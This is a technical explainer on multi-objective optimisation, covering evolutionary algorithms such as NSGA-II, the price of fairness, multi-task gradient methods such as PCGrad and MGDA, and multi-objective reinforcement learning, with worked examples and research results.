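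This affects the search as well as the final choice. In random populations of ten solutions, about 30% belonged to the first layer with two objectives and more than 90% with six. When nearly every solution is in the first layer, sorting by dominance removes almost nothing, and NSGA-II depends on crowding distance alone. Combining parents also helps less. With more than 13 objectives, two Pareto-optimal strings differed in as many bits as two random ones, so good solutions had little in common to pass on.

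The person who makes the final choice faces a similar problem. Plotting every pair of objectives against each other takes one chart for two objectives and 45 for ten. Some decision methods also require a judgement on every pair, so ten objectives need 45 judgements. Weights or targets are easier to supply because their number grows only in proportion to the number of objectives. According to Allmendinger and colleagues, solving a single scalarised problem also becomes only moderately harder as objectives are added, so a designer who already knows the right weights avoids most of these difficulties.

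### Why NSGA-II fails with three objectives

Zheng and Doerr (2022), in *Runtime Analysis for the NSGA-II*, proved that adding a third objective can drastically worsen NSGA-II's performance, even on a very easy problem. In the two-objective version, called OneMinMax, a solution is a string of n bits, and the objectives are the number of zeros and the number of ones. Every string is Pareto optimal, so the algorithm only has to find one string for each of the n + 1 possible numbers of ones. With a population size N of at least 4(n + 1), NSGA-II does so in an expected number of evaluations of order Nn log n.

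For three objectives, Zheng and Doerr used the number of zeros in the whole string, the number of ones in its first half and the number of ones in its second half. The front now has (n/2 + 1)² points. They proved that if the population is at most a fixed multiple of this size, the time NSGA-II needs to find the whole front grows exponentially with n². For most of that time, the population misses a constant fraction of the front. They proved a similar result for four or more objectives, and *Difficulties of the NSGA-II with the Many-Objective LeadingOnes Problem* (2024) extends it to another standard test problem.

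The cause is the crowding distance, which treats each objective separately. Zheng and Doerr illustrate this with five solutions to a four-objective problem:

- (99, 101, 0, 200) and (101, 99, 0, 200), which are almost the same
- (0, 200, 99, 101) and (0, 200, 101, 99), which are also almost the same
- (100, 100, 100, 100), which is far from all the others

The isolated solution is the one to keep. But its neighbours on the first objective score 99 and 101, and its neighbours on the other three are just as close, so its crowding distance is only 0.08. For each of the other solutions, every objective adds at least 0.98 to the crowding distance. With two objectives, an isolated solution can't get a low crowding distance in this way, because sorting a layer by one objective also sorts it by the other in reverse, so a solution has the same neighbours in both lists.

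In the proof, the algorithm loses points on the front because of ties in crowding distance. Each objective takes few distinct values, so at most 4n + 6 solutions in the three-objective problem can have a crowding distance above zero. For n = 400 that is 1,606 solutions, while the front has 40,401 points. The rest tie at zero, so the algorithm deletes many of them at random, including the only copies of some points on the front.

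Zheng and Doerr's experiments matched the theory. They ran NSGA-II for 1,000 rounds on a problem with four objectives and n = 40, whose front has 441 points. Coverage of the front soon stalled, and larger populations, up to 112,896, helped only slightly. GSEMO, a simple algorithm that keeps one solution for every non-dominated combination of scores it has found, covered the whole front after about 88,000 evaluations on average. The smallest NSGA-II runs used about 1.8 million evaluations without covering the front.

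The comparison shows that a better search can avoid most of this computation. It also concerns finding every point on the front, which is a demanding goal, and an engineer may be content with a good sample.

Doerr and colleagues repaired NSGA-II by changing only how it breaks ties in crowding distance. Their version chooses as evenly as possible from the different combinations of scores, rather than at random from all tied solutions, which protects rare combinations. They proved that it finds the whole front in polynomial time on three standard problems when the number of objectives is fixed. For one of these problems, the length of the hardest jump must also be fixed. Breaking ties this way took about ten times as long as doing it at random, but only 15% as long as sorting the solutions into layers.

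Zheng and colleagues changed crowding distance to measure how far apart two solutions are on all objectives together, and to look for the closest solution among those that score higher on a given objective. In the example with five solutions, the isolated solution's distance rises from 0.08 to 8. They proved that the repaired algorithm is as fast, up to constant factors, as SMS-EMOA and NSGA-III on four standard problems. NSGA-III, Deb and Jain's successor to NSGA-II, assigns solutions to reference points instead of using crowding distance (*Towards a Rigorous Understanding of the Population Dynamics of the NSGA-III*, 2025). It then gives priority to solutions near rarely used reference points.

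The repairs don't make the front smaller. For strings of 40 bits, the standard version of OneMinMax has 41 points on its front with two objectives, 441 with four, 14,641 with eight and 59,049 with ten. A population has to be at least that large to hold them all. *Improved Runtime Guarantees for the SPEA2 Multi-Objective Optimizer* (2025) recommends another algorithm, SPEA2, when the best population size is unknown, because its speed depends less on that choice. But the paper's guarantees don't cover populations smaller than the front, which are hard to avoid with many objectives.

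### What fairness costs in total value

Search time is one cost of an added objective. Another is the value that the designer gives up to satisfy it, which remains even if the search is perfect. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011) put limits on this loss for problems in which n parties share scarce resources and each party's utility is an objective. They defined the price of fairness as

(highest attainable total utility − total utility of the fair solution) ÷ highest attainable total utility.

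Two definitions of fairness are common. Max-min fairness raises the utility of the worst-off party as far as possible, then that of the next worst-off, and so on. If the parties have different maximum utilities, it compares the share of its own maximum that each party gets. Proportional fairness maximises the product of the utilities. Changing the units of one party's utility doesn't change the solution, because it multiplies every product by the same number.

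Suppose four parties share one unit of a resource, and each can have a utility of at most 1. Parties 1 and 2 each need half a unit to reach 1, and parties 3 and 4 each need the full unit.

| Rule | Parties 1 and 2 | Parties 3 and 4 | Total | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 1 each | 0 each | 2 | – |
| Proportional fairness | 0.5 each | 0.25 each | 1.5 | 25% |
| Max-min fairness | 0.33 each | 0.33 each | 1.33 | 33% |

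Proportional fairness gives each of the four parties a quarter of the resource. Max-min fairness gives more to the parties who use it least efficiently, so it reduces total utility more in this example.

Bertsimas and colleagues proved that, for n parties with equal maximum utilities, the price of fairness is at most 1 − (2√n − 1)/n under proportional fairness and 1 − 4n/(n + 1)² under max-min fairness. They assumed that the set of attainable utilities is convex, meaning that any blend of two attainable outcomes is also attainable.

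| Parties | Bound for proportional fairness | Bound for max-min fairness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 11% |
| 4 | 25% | 36% |
| 9 | 44% | 64% |
| 100 | 81% | 96% |

The example with four parties reaches the proportional bound exactly. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025) shows that for any number of parties n, some problem reaches the max-min bound, but that the proportional bound is exact only when n is a perfect square. For two parties, the proportional bound is 8.6%, but the true maximum is 6.7%.

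The following example reaches 6.7%. Suppose the first party's utility, x, ranges from 0 to 1, and the second party's is at most 1 − 0.732x. The total utility is highest at (1, 0.268), where it is about 1.268. The product of the two utilities is highest at about (0.683, 0.5), where the total is about 1.183, or 6.7% lower.

If the parties have different maximum utilities, the price can be higher. The worst case is one party with a great deal to gain and many others with very little. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* shows that the largest possible price then approaches 100% at a rate of about 1/n under both definitions. Researchers have sometimes found much lower prices in particular systems. For example, the paper cites a 2014 result by Dickerson and colleagues that the price of fairness is low in the standard model of kidney exchange. The bounds give only the largest possible loss,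 so a planner has to calculate the actual loss for the problem at hand.

The loss comes from refusing to let some parties end up with almost nothing, not from the number of parties by itself, since the highest total already counts every party. All three solutions in the example are on the Pareto front, so the 25% loss is a trade-off, not waste. Someone whose true utility includes fairness may be better off accepting it.

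### The cost of agreeing on objectives

The calculations so far assume that the objectives are settled. If several people and AI systems have to agree on them first, they need to communicate. Nayebi (2025), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, models N agents, some of them human, who exchange messages until their estimates of M objectives are approximately equal with high probability. He proves a lower bound on the communication they need, and this bound grows with both M and N. More computing power doesn't remove it, because the bound counts only the information exchanged.

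A lower bound of this kind comes from hard cases, where the objectives and the agents' initial beliefs allow no quicker way to agree. Agents may need much less discussion if the objectives overlap or if they agree from the start. The bound also measures messages rather than lost utility, so it can't be added to the price of fairness. Nayebi concludes that people can't expect to encode all human values and should agree on a shorter list or on priorities. That reduces communication but brings back the risk of omitting something important.

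### Objectives that make the search easier

An added objective can also speed up a search, even when the designer cares about only one objective. Knowles, Watson and Corne (2001) split a single objective into several to remove local optima, a technique they called multi-objectivisation. Jensen (2004) used the term "helper objectives" for extra objectives that guide a search in a similar way.

Suppose the score to be maximised is the sum of two parts, and the search can move only between neighbouring designs in this table.

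| Design | First part | Second part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Q | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| R | 0 | 5 | 5 |

A search that accepts only a higher total gets stuck at P, because Q's total is lower. If the parts are separate objectives, Q is better than P on the second part, so P doesn't dominate it. An algorithm that keeps non-dominated designs therefore keeps Q as well and can reach R from it.

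When a sum is split in this way, a design with the highest total is always on the front. The search can also still accept any step that raises the total, because such a step must improve at least one part. However, the search has to keep more designs and may spend time on ones that lead to no improvement.

Ansari and Mansha (2014), in *Simulation based Hardness Evaluation of a Multi-Objective Genetic Algorithm*, cite evidence that adding objectives can make a problem easier or harder to solve. They cite proofs by Neumann and Wegener (2008) that two single-objective problems, finding shortest paths and minimum spanning trees, can be solved more efficiently in a multi-objective form. They also cite Brockhoff, Friedrich and colleagues (2007), who found that when a problem has a plateau, a region where every solution has the same score, some added objectives speed up the search and others slow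 it down.

The difference comes from whether the new objective rises or falls towards the goal. For example, a search may have to cross a plateau of ten steps to reach the goal. At each step it tries a move forwards or backwards with equal probability, except at the start, where it can only try to move forwards. The main score is the same across the plateau, so the search accepts every move and needs 100 attempts on average to reach the goal. If the new objective rises towards the goal, every forward move dominates the current solution and every backward move is dominated. The search then accepts only forward moves and needs 19 attempts on average. If the new objective falls towards the goal, the search rejects every forward move and never reaches it.

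Brockhoff and colleagues' results therefore don't support a general rule that more objectives make a problem harder or easier. A helper is most useful when the designer knows roughly where good solutions lie, and a wrong guess can leave the designer worse off than having no helper. Ansari and Mansha's own test, a small game simulation, had too few runs to draw a conclusion. Four of six runs with three objectives failed to settle, compared with two of six when the only objective was the player's survival time.

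### Dropping redundant objectives

An engineer with ten objectives can sometimes manage with five. That would cut the grid of weights from 92,378 vectors to 1,001 and raise the chance that one of two random options dominates the other from 1 in 512 to 1 in 16.

For computing the front, an objective is redundant if removing it leaves every dominance relation unchanged. Suppose the four designs have a third score equal to the sum of the other two. B still dominates D and nothing else changes, so the third score can be dropped. If the third score is instead 3 for B and 3.1 for D, dropping it makes B appear to dominate D, although B is 0.1 worse on the third score. A designer who considers 0.1 negligible can still drop it. Reduction methods can look for the smallest set of objectives that keeps every such error below a chosen limit.

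An objective may still be needed even if it can be predicted from another. In OneMinMax, the number of zeros is always n minus the number of ones, so each count can be calculated from the other. But the two conflict completely, and if the count of zeros is dropped, the only optimal string is all ones. A strong positive correlation is a better reason to drop an objective than a strong negative correlation, which indicates a trade-off that the designer needs to see.

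Even a positive correlation may hold only among the designs examined so far. If it fails elsewhere, the objective dropped as redundant becomes an omitted attribute, which the optimiser can worsen to improve the others. The designer can check for this with little extra computation by leaving the dropped objective out of the search but calculating it for the designs on the final front. If it is well below the level that the correlation predicted, it wasn't redundant and should go back into the search.

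## Training one neural network on several losses

An evolutionary algorithm can keep many compromises at once, but someone who trains a neural network usually wants one network that handles every task. For example, a network in a self-driving car might label the objects in a camera image and estimate their distances. Each task has its own loss, an error score that training tries to reduce. The tasks share most of the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Sharing saves computation and can improve accuracy, because what the network learns for one task may help with another. But changing a shared parameter to lower one loss can raise another.

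### When gradients conflict

The gradient of a loss lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. Training moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction, and the learning rate controls the size of the step. Two gradients can be compared by their inner product, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, call two gradients conflicting if the cosine of the angle between them is negative, which happens exactly when their inner product is negative.

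Suppose two tasks share two parameters, and the gradients of their losses are g₁ = (4, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1). The inner product is 4 × (−1) + 0 × 1 = −4, so a small gradient descent step on either loss alone raises the other. If the engineer minimises the plain sum of the losses, the gradient is (3, 1). Its inner product with g₁ is 12 and with g₂ is −2, so a small descent step lowers the first loss and raises the second.

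Conflict between two tasks' gradients isn't necessarily harmful, as Yu and colleagues agree. A small step down the gradient of the summed loss still lowers the total loss as fast as any step of that size can. Yu and colleagues expect harm when the gradients conflict, one is much larger than the other, and the total loss curves steeply. A step then lowers the dominant task's loss less than its gradient predicts and raises the other task's loss more.

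### Two repairs

Yu and colleagues' method, PCGrad, removes the conflicting part of each gradient:

1. Compute the gradient of each loss.
2. Compare each gradient gᵢ with the others in random order. Whenever its inner product with another gradient gⱼ is negative, replace gᵢ with gᵢ − (gᵢ·gⱼ ÷ ‖gⱼ‖²)gⱼ, where ‖gⱼ‖ is the length of gⱼ.
3. Add up the adjusted gradients and step in the opposite direction.

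In the example, g₁ becomes (2, 2), which is at right angles to the original g₂, and g₂ becomes (0, 1), which is at right angles to the original g₁. They add up to (2, 3).

The multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) looks for a direction that improves every loss. *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (Sener and Koltun, 2018) adapted it to large neural networks.

1. Compute the gradient of each loss.
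2. Find the weighted average of the gradients that has the shortest length, using weights that are not negative and add up to 1.
3. If that length is zero, stop. Otherwise, step in the opposite direction.

With two losses, the weight on g₁ is (g₂ − g₁)·g₂ ÷ ‖g₁ − g₂‖², limited to between 0 and 1. In the example this is 6/26, or about 0.23, and the weighted average is about (0.15, 0.77). The table gives each loss's rate of change per unit of distance moved.

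| Method | Combined gradient | First loss | Second loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (3, 1) | −3.79 | +0.63 | −3.16 |
| PCGrad | (2, 3) | −2.22 | −0.28 | −2.50 |
| MGDA | (0.15, 0.77) | −0.78 | −0.78 | −1.57 |

Both repairs lower both losses, but they lower the total more slowly than the plain sum does. PCGrad can still lower the total more if steps are large and the loss is curved. Suppose moving the first parameter by x adds 5x² to the total loss. With a learning rate of 0.2, the plain sum then lowers the total by 0.2 and PCGrad lowers it by 1.0. With a learning rate of 0.02, the plain sum lowers it by 0.182 and PCGrad by 0.172. A comparison of the two methods can therefore depend on the learning rate.

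PCGrad's combined gradient (2, 3) equals 1.25g₁ + 3g₂, so a weighted sum of the losses with weights 1.25 and 3 gives the same step. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) proves that PCGrad always amounts to reweighting the losses at each step. MGDA also does this by construction. The practical question is whether weights that change at every step work better than well-chosen fixed ones.

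MGDA and PCGrad can also stop too early. If the gradients are (4, 0) and (−1, 0), no step improves both losses, so both methods stop, although following the plain sum of the gradients could still lower the total loss. A point where no small step improves every loss is called Pareto stationary. Every point on the Pareto front is Pareto stationary, but so are some points that are not on it. Yu and colleagues expect gradients to point in exactly opposite directions only rarely, because each training step uses a small random sample of the data. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) adds that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step, which makes it hard to prove where it converges with more than two tasks.

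### Do the repairs help?

The first results were very favourable. Yu and colleagues reported that PCGrad improved performance by more than 30 percentage points in multi-task reinforcement learning. Sener and Koltun reported that MGDA beat every method they compared it with, including training a separate network for each task.

Kurin and colleagues compared the plain sum of the losses with PCGrad, MGDA and several other special optimisers, and none consistently beat it. Their tasks were reading two overlapping digits, recognising 40 attributes in photographs of celebrities (the CelebA dataset), interpreting street scenes (Cityscapes), and controlling a simulated robot arm on 10 or 50 tasks. They tuned the usual protections against overfitting, which is when a network fits its training data too closely and does worse on new data. For the robot arm, they also put the rewards of different tasks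 on a common scale, and they attribute the plain sum's poor score in Yu and colleagues' robot tests to the lack of such scaling.

The plain sum was also faster, because it needs only one gradient calculation per step, while PCGrad needs one for each task. On CelebA, PCGrad took about 35 times as long. With 50 robot tasks, one run took about 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with PCGrad or MGDA. Sener and Koltun's shortcut avoids most of this extra computation in networks where the tasks share an early part and then branch. It computes gradients only at the branching point.

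Kurin and colleagues suggest that special optimisers help mainly by reducing overfitting. On CelebA, training on the plain sum of the losses without any protection against overfitting drove every task's training loss towards its minimum, so conflict between tasks wasn't preventing the network from learning. Stopping this training early was enough to match the special optimisers.

Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, compared special multi-task optimisers with weighted sums whose weights they had tuned. They trained small networks to translate English into French and one other language, trying nine weightings at each of six learning rates, which made 54 networks for each language pair. With Chinese or German as the second language, the special optimisers only reached points on the trade-off front that the weighted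 sums had already found. With Romanian, which had much less data, a weighting of about 30 to 70 gave the best test results on both languages, while the special optimisers kept nearly equal weights and did clearly worse.

Xin and colleagues also collected the error rates that different papers had reported for CelebA. For MGDA, these ranged from 8.25% to 10.82%, a wider spread than the gaps between methods in Xin and colleagues' own tests. In the translation experiments, results varied six to seven times as much across just three learning rates as across random seeds. A new method can therefore appear better just because its developers tuned it more carefully than the methods they compared it with.

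The two critiques disagree about equal weights. Kurin and colleagues found them good enough on Cityscapes, where one loss is about ten times as large as the other. Xin and colleagues found that most of the best networks there were trained with a weight below 0.2 on the larger loss. Good weights take work to find. In *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*, Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023) searched for them by training 12 networks in parallel and regularly replacing the worst with altered copies of the best. On recognising objects in six styles of image, their weights gave an average accuracy of 48.0%, against 46.8% for equal weights and 42.8% for PCGrad, which was not designed for such a problem. On CelebA, the best weighted sum and the best special optimiser differed by only 0.01 points.

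Royer and colleagues also found that conflicts became more common late in training, while the loss kept falling. One would expect this near the Pareto front, where few steps can still improve every task. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that conflicts also rise sharply in reinforcement learning once the agent reaches the front.

### When a network is too small for its tasks

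Minimising a weighted sum of losses can miss points on the non-convex parts of a Pareto front, and this limit applies to neural networks too. In *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) worked out when it matters for a simple type of network, in which every task uses the same inputs and a linear layer with q units feeds a separate linear output for each of k tasks.

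If q is at least k, the network can reach the lowest possible loss on every task at once. The front is then a single point, and any positive weights lead to it. If q is less than k, the tasks have to share units, so lowering the loss on one task can raise it on another.

For one shared unit (q = 1), Hu and colleagues consider the best predictions that a linear model could make for each task alone. They prove that weighted sums can reach the whole Pareto front if no two tasks' predictions have a negative inner product, after flipping the signs of some tasks' predictions if needed. Flips are allowed because each task's output can multiply the shared unit by −1. The condition is also necessary under two technical assumptions about the front. For q = k − 1, where k is the number of tasks, the same condition applies to the inverse of the matrix of inner products. They leave the cases in between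 open.

With two tasks, at most one flip is needed. With three tasks whose inner products are all negative, flipping one task makes two of the inner products positive but leaves the third negative, so the condition fails. If each pair were equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the others, the condition would hold with probability 1 in 2 for three tasks, 1 in 64 for five and about 1 in 69 billion for ten.

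Hu and colleagues tested a case with q = 1 that fails the condition, in which the network predicts the forces at three joints of a robot arm. They tried 100,000 random weightings, and the results clustered near the corners and edges of the front, where the network does well on only one or two tasks. MGDA found a more balanced point in the middle.

This is compatible with Xin and colleagues' translation results, which involved two tasks at a time and much larger, non-linear networks. The missing points matter mainly to someone who needs a small network to perform acceptably on every task.

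### Harder tests

Gama and Grassi (2025), in *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*, argue that the earlier critiques used problems that were too easy. They compared newer optimisers with equal weights and with fixed weights found by averaging the weights a special optimiser used during a run. The table gives the average change in performance compared with a separate network for each task.

| Problem | Equal weights | Fixed weights | Best special optimiser |
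|---|---|---|---|
| Classify one digit and redraw another | −9.0% | −3.3% | −2.1% |
| Cityscapes with three tasks and more object classes | −5.3% | +0.1% | +0.6% |
| Eleven properties of molecules (QM9) | −135.7% | −53.7% | −53.6% |

Equal weights did much worse than the best optimiser on all three problems, but fixed weights came close to matching it. On QM9, Gama and Grassi took the fixed weights from a run with a different learning rate, because the first set gave results from about −50% to −95%. The older methods did less well on the digit problem, where PCGrad scored −8.2% and a fast version of MGDA scored −6.4%, so Gama and Grassi left both out of the harder tests.

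They also measured how closely each task's gradient agreed with the average direction. The mean cosine similarity was about 0.7 on problems where equal weights performed as well as the special optimisers, 0.45 on the harder versions of Cityscapes and 0.3 on QM9. Low agreement may therefore warn that equal weights will fail, even though the number of conflicts late in a run is a poor guide to whether training is going well.

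More recent work tries to avoid computing a separate gradient for each loss. *SIMS* (2026) does this by combining the losses into one number before computing any gradient. *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (2026) describes a method that matches or beats gradient-based optimisers without extra computation on problems with weak conflict, including CelebA. If such methods also work on problems like QM9, saving computation will no longer be a reason to prefer fixed weights.

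### Choosing what to change

If a jointly trained network performs poorly, an engineer should first tune the learning rate, the regularisation and the loss weights. Royer and colleagues found that the ranking of loss weights changed little with network size, so the engineer can search for good weights with a small network and reuse them in a large one. *AutoScale* (2025) compared 19 sets of loss weights and found that the better ones tended to give the tasks gradients of similar size, which is easy to check. With many tasks, running a newer specialised optimiser once and keeping the average of its loss weights may take less compute than a search.

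Adding capacity may improve the Pareto front itself, even if tuning the weights only moves the network along it. In Xin and colleagues' translation tests, training ran at 11.5 steps per second with a weighted sum and 4.8 with MGDA. A network four times as deep, trained with a weighted sum, ran at 5.5 steps per second and improved the whole front. The larger network was clearly a better use of about the same computing time per step as MGDA, though it also takes more computation to run after training.

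Separate networks make sense when sharing one makes some tasks much worse. On QM9, the best joint network did 15% better than a separate network on one property but 390% worse on another, and the median property was 21% worse. Giving the worst-affected properties their own networks could remove most of this drop in performance while the others continue to share. A special optimiser is most useful when a single small network must handle every task without neglecting any.

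## Giving a reinforcement learning agent several rewards

A designer who gives a reinforcement learning agent a separate reward for each objective still needs a rule for combining the rewards. The possible rules are the same as for choosing a design, but an agent acts over many steps and its results depend partly on chance. A rule can therefore apply to each step, to the total of each run or to the average over many runs, and the best policy may depend on which of these the designer chooses.

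### One reward for each objective

Researchers call the usual setting, with its states, actions, rewards and discount factor γ, a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. In a multi-objective Markov decision process, the reward is a vector, which is a list with one entry per objective. The value of a policy is then also a vector:

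V = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

Here Rₜ is the reward vector at step t, and E means the average over all the ways a run can turn out.

If the utility is a weighted sum with weights w, the problem becomes an ordinary one. Weighting the totals gives the same result as weighting the rewards at each step and then adding them up:

w·V = E[w·R₀ + γ(w·R₁) + γ²(w·R₂) + …]

The designer can therefore give the agent the single reward w·R and use any standard algorithm, as *AETDICE* (2026) sets out. Developers of language models often add up rewards this way. If three policies A, B and C have average returns of (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10), then, as with designs, no weights will make the agent choose B.

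This shortcut doesn't work for non-linear rules. Suppose the utility is the smaller of the two totals, and the agent receives (4, 0) and then (0, 4). The totals are (4, 4), so the utility is 4. But the smaller reward is 0 at both steps, so applying the rule at each step and adding the results gives 0. Standard algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which splits the value of a state into the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state. With a non-linear rule, this split doesn't work because how much a later reward adds to the utility depends on what the agent has already collected.

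### Average results and single runs

Suppose again that the agent can toss a fair coin before each run to choose between A and C. If the utility is the smaller of the two values, the policy's utility depends on when the agent's designer takes the smaller value.

| Policy | Average returns | Utility of the average returns | Average utility of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| B | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |
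| C | (0, 10) | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flip between A and C | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 |

When the rule applies to average returns, the coin flip has a utility of 5 and B has 4. But each single run of the coin flip ends at (10, 0) or (0, 10), so if the rule applies to each run, the coin flip has a utility of 0 and B still has 4. A biased coin also has a higher utility than B on average returns, as long as the probability of A is between 0.4 and 0.6.

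The scalarised expected returns (SER) criterion applies the utility function to the average returns, while expected scalarised returns (ESR) applies it to each run's returns and then averages the results. The two give the same value whenever the utility function is a weighted sum.

SER suits policies that run many times, when only the overall result matters. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, give the example of a company that processes many videos every day and cares about its average power use, throughput and delay. ESR suits cases where each run must turn out well, such as medical treatment. Either can suit the same task. Hayes and colleagues describe a commuter whose employer has flexible hours, so early days make up for late ones and SER fits. If the employer fines every late arrival, the commuter should use ESR.

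Under SER, allowing random choices also makes the search easier, because the policies that weighted sums can find, and random mixtures of them, include a best policy for any utility that rises with every objective. In the example, the agent needs to find only A and C. But some random policies are unacceptable however good their average results, such as one that occasionally floods the town below a reservoir. If the designer rules out random choices, B is again the best policy under both criteria.

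Some harms depend on what happens within a single step. Many light bumps to a car, for example, don't add up to one serious crash. Mertens and colleagues argue that a single task can involve harms on several timescales, and illustrate this with three workers who share three toxic tasks. A worker's daily dose is the task's toxicity multiplied by one minus the worker's skill, plus random variation. Harm rises steeply at around 25 units in a day or 400 in a 30-day month.

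| Worker | Skill | Task | Toxicity | Daily dose | Monthly dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 70 | 17.5 | 525 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 2 | 25 | 10 | 300 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 3 | 10 | 8 | 240 |

This schedule keeps every daily dose below 25, but worker 1's monthly total goes well over 400. Giving worker 2 the first task on some days lowers that total, but worker 2 then gets a dose of 28 on those days. A responsible employer has to weigh daily, monthly and long-term exposure together, and Mertens and colleagues point out that existing methods optimise for only one of them.

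### What the agent has to remember

With a non-linear utility, the best action can depend on the rewards the agent has already received. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) gives a two-step example. The first step gives a reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, whatever the agent does. At the second step, the agent chooses between the same two rewards. The utility of a run is the smaller of its two reward totals.

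An agent that remembers the first reward chooses the other one and scores 4 in every run. An agent that sees only the current state chooses wrongly half the time and scores 2 on average. The usual solution is to add the running total of each reward to the state, so that the agent can learn a different action for each total. Memory matters in this example only because the rule applies to each run. Under SER, an agent without memory could choose at random at the second step, for average returns of (4, 4) and a utility of 4. In other tasks, agents may need memory under SER too.

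Vamplew and Foale point out that an agent relying on running totals of its rewards still needs rewards after training, unlike an ordinary agent. Earlier work had overlooked this practical problem. Engineers who train robots to fold clothes or open doors may use thermal cameras, motion capture and accelerometers to calculate the rewards, and this equipment may be too expensive to install wherever the robot works.

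Engineers can instead train a model to predict the rewards, but prediction loses information. In the example, the model would predict the average first reward, (2, 2), every time. The agent could not tell which reward it had received, so its score would fall back to 2. If another route always gave (3, 3) in total, the agent would do better to take that route and score 3. Vamplew and Foale therefore recommend training with predicted rewards from the start if the real ones won't be available later. According to *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), rewards meant only to guide learning may also need their own entry, so that the agent doesn't count them as utility.

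### Whether one reward is enough

In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) made a different claim in *Reward is enough*, that intelligence and its associated abilities can arise from maximising a reward. For example, a squirrel that tries to minimise hunger needs to recognise good nuts, handle them and remember where it hid them. Their argument is mainly about abilities, but they also state that one reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and different attitudes to risk.

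Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that a single number is too restrictive. Weighted sums miss compromises in the concave parts of a Pareto front, and a single number can't represent strict priorities. An agent that has seen only the combined reward also has little information to help it adapt if people change the weights. Silver and colleagues had described multi-objective learning as a special case of maximising one reward, but Vamplew and colleagues argue that maximising one reward is the special case, because a single reward is a list with one entry.

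Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for collecting round pebbles and invents technologies and builds a corporation to collect more. Vamplew and colleagues also object on safety grounds, and see this example as a warning about maximising one quantity without limit. They concede that a single reward is enough for some abilities, including learning and imitation, and that separate rewards would not guarantee control over a superhuman system.

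The two sides are partly answering different questions. Vamplew and colleagues accept that evolution produced animals with many separate drives while optimising only for reproductive success. This fits Silver and colleagues' claim that one reward can give rise to complex abilities, but it doesn't show that a designer can write down one reward that captures a particular set of preferences.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider rules that rank policies by their average return on each reward, as under SER. They prove that if a single reward ranks all policies in the same order as such a rule, some weighted sum of the original rewards does too (Theorem 1). Except in trivial cases, no single reward can reproduce strict priorities among objectives, a constraint on one objective, or a rule that counts only the lowest return.

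The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The single reward depends only on the current state and action.
- The states, actions and discount factor stay the same.
- The reward has to rank every pair of policies correctly, not just put the right one first.

The last assumption matters most. Any fixed policy that involves no chance is the best policy under some reward. Skalse and Abate think it is not enough for a reward to make the right policy best, because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment. They say the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly.

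Dropping the first assumption helps under ESR but not under SER. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) note in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that a designer can reward each step according to how much it raises the utility of the run so far. In Vamplew and Foale's two-step example, an agent that balanced the totals would get 0 for the first step and 4 for the second. This is a single reward, but calculating it requires both running totals.

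Under SER, even a reward that depends on the whole past can't reproduce the ranking. A coin flip between A and C earns the average of their rewards, so it can't rank above both. Yet its utility under SER is 5, while A and C each have a utility of 0. This ranking violates a principle that Bowling and colleagues call independence, which says that someone who likes two options equally should not care which of them a coin toss offers. Accepting independence rules out non-linear utilities of average returns. A power company or a video service may have good reason to reject the principle, since the company benefits from the average itself.

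Skalse and Abate prove a similar limit on attitudes to risk. Someone might prefer a guaranteed return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0, although the gamble has a higher average. If the discount factor is at least 0.5, no reward based only on the current state and action can turn the return into a standard risk-averse utility, such as its logarithm, across all possible runs. This result does not necessarily refute Silver and colleagues' claim about risk, because their definition of an environment allows rewards to depend on the past.

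### Objectives with different time horizons

Even a weighted sum can fail if the objectives have different discount factors. In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) considers an agent that chooses between work and play each day. Play gives a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work gives a reward of 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two discounted totals.

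| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same table and puts work off again, so it ends up playing every day, which is the worst of the four plans.

Pitis proves that no fixed way of combining such objectives satisfies the following conditions:

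- The agent's preferences, and those behind each objective, follow the standard axioms of expected utility, which include independence.
- What the agent prefers today for tomorrow is what it will prefer tomorrow.
- If every objective is indifferent between two options, so is the agent.
- The method works for any set of objectives, and each of them counts.

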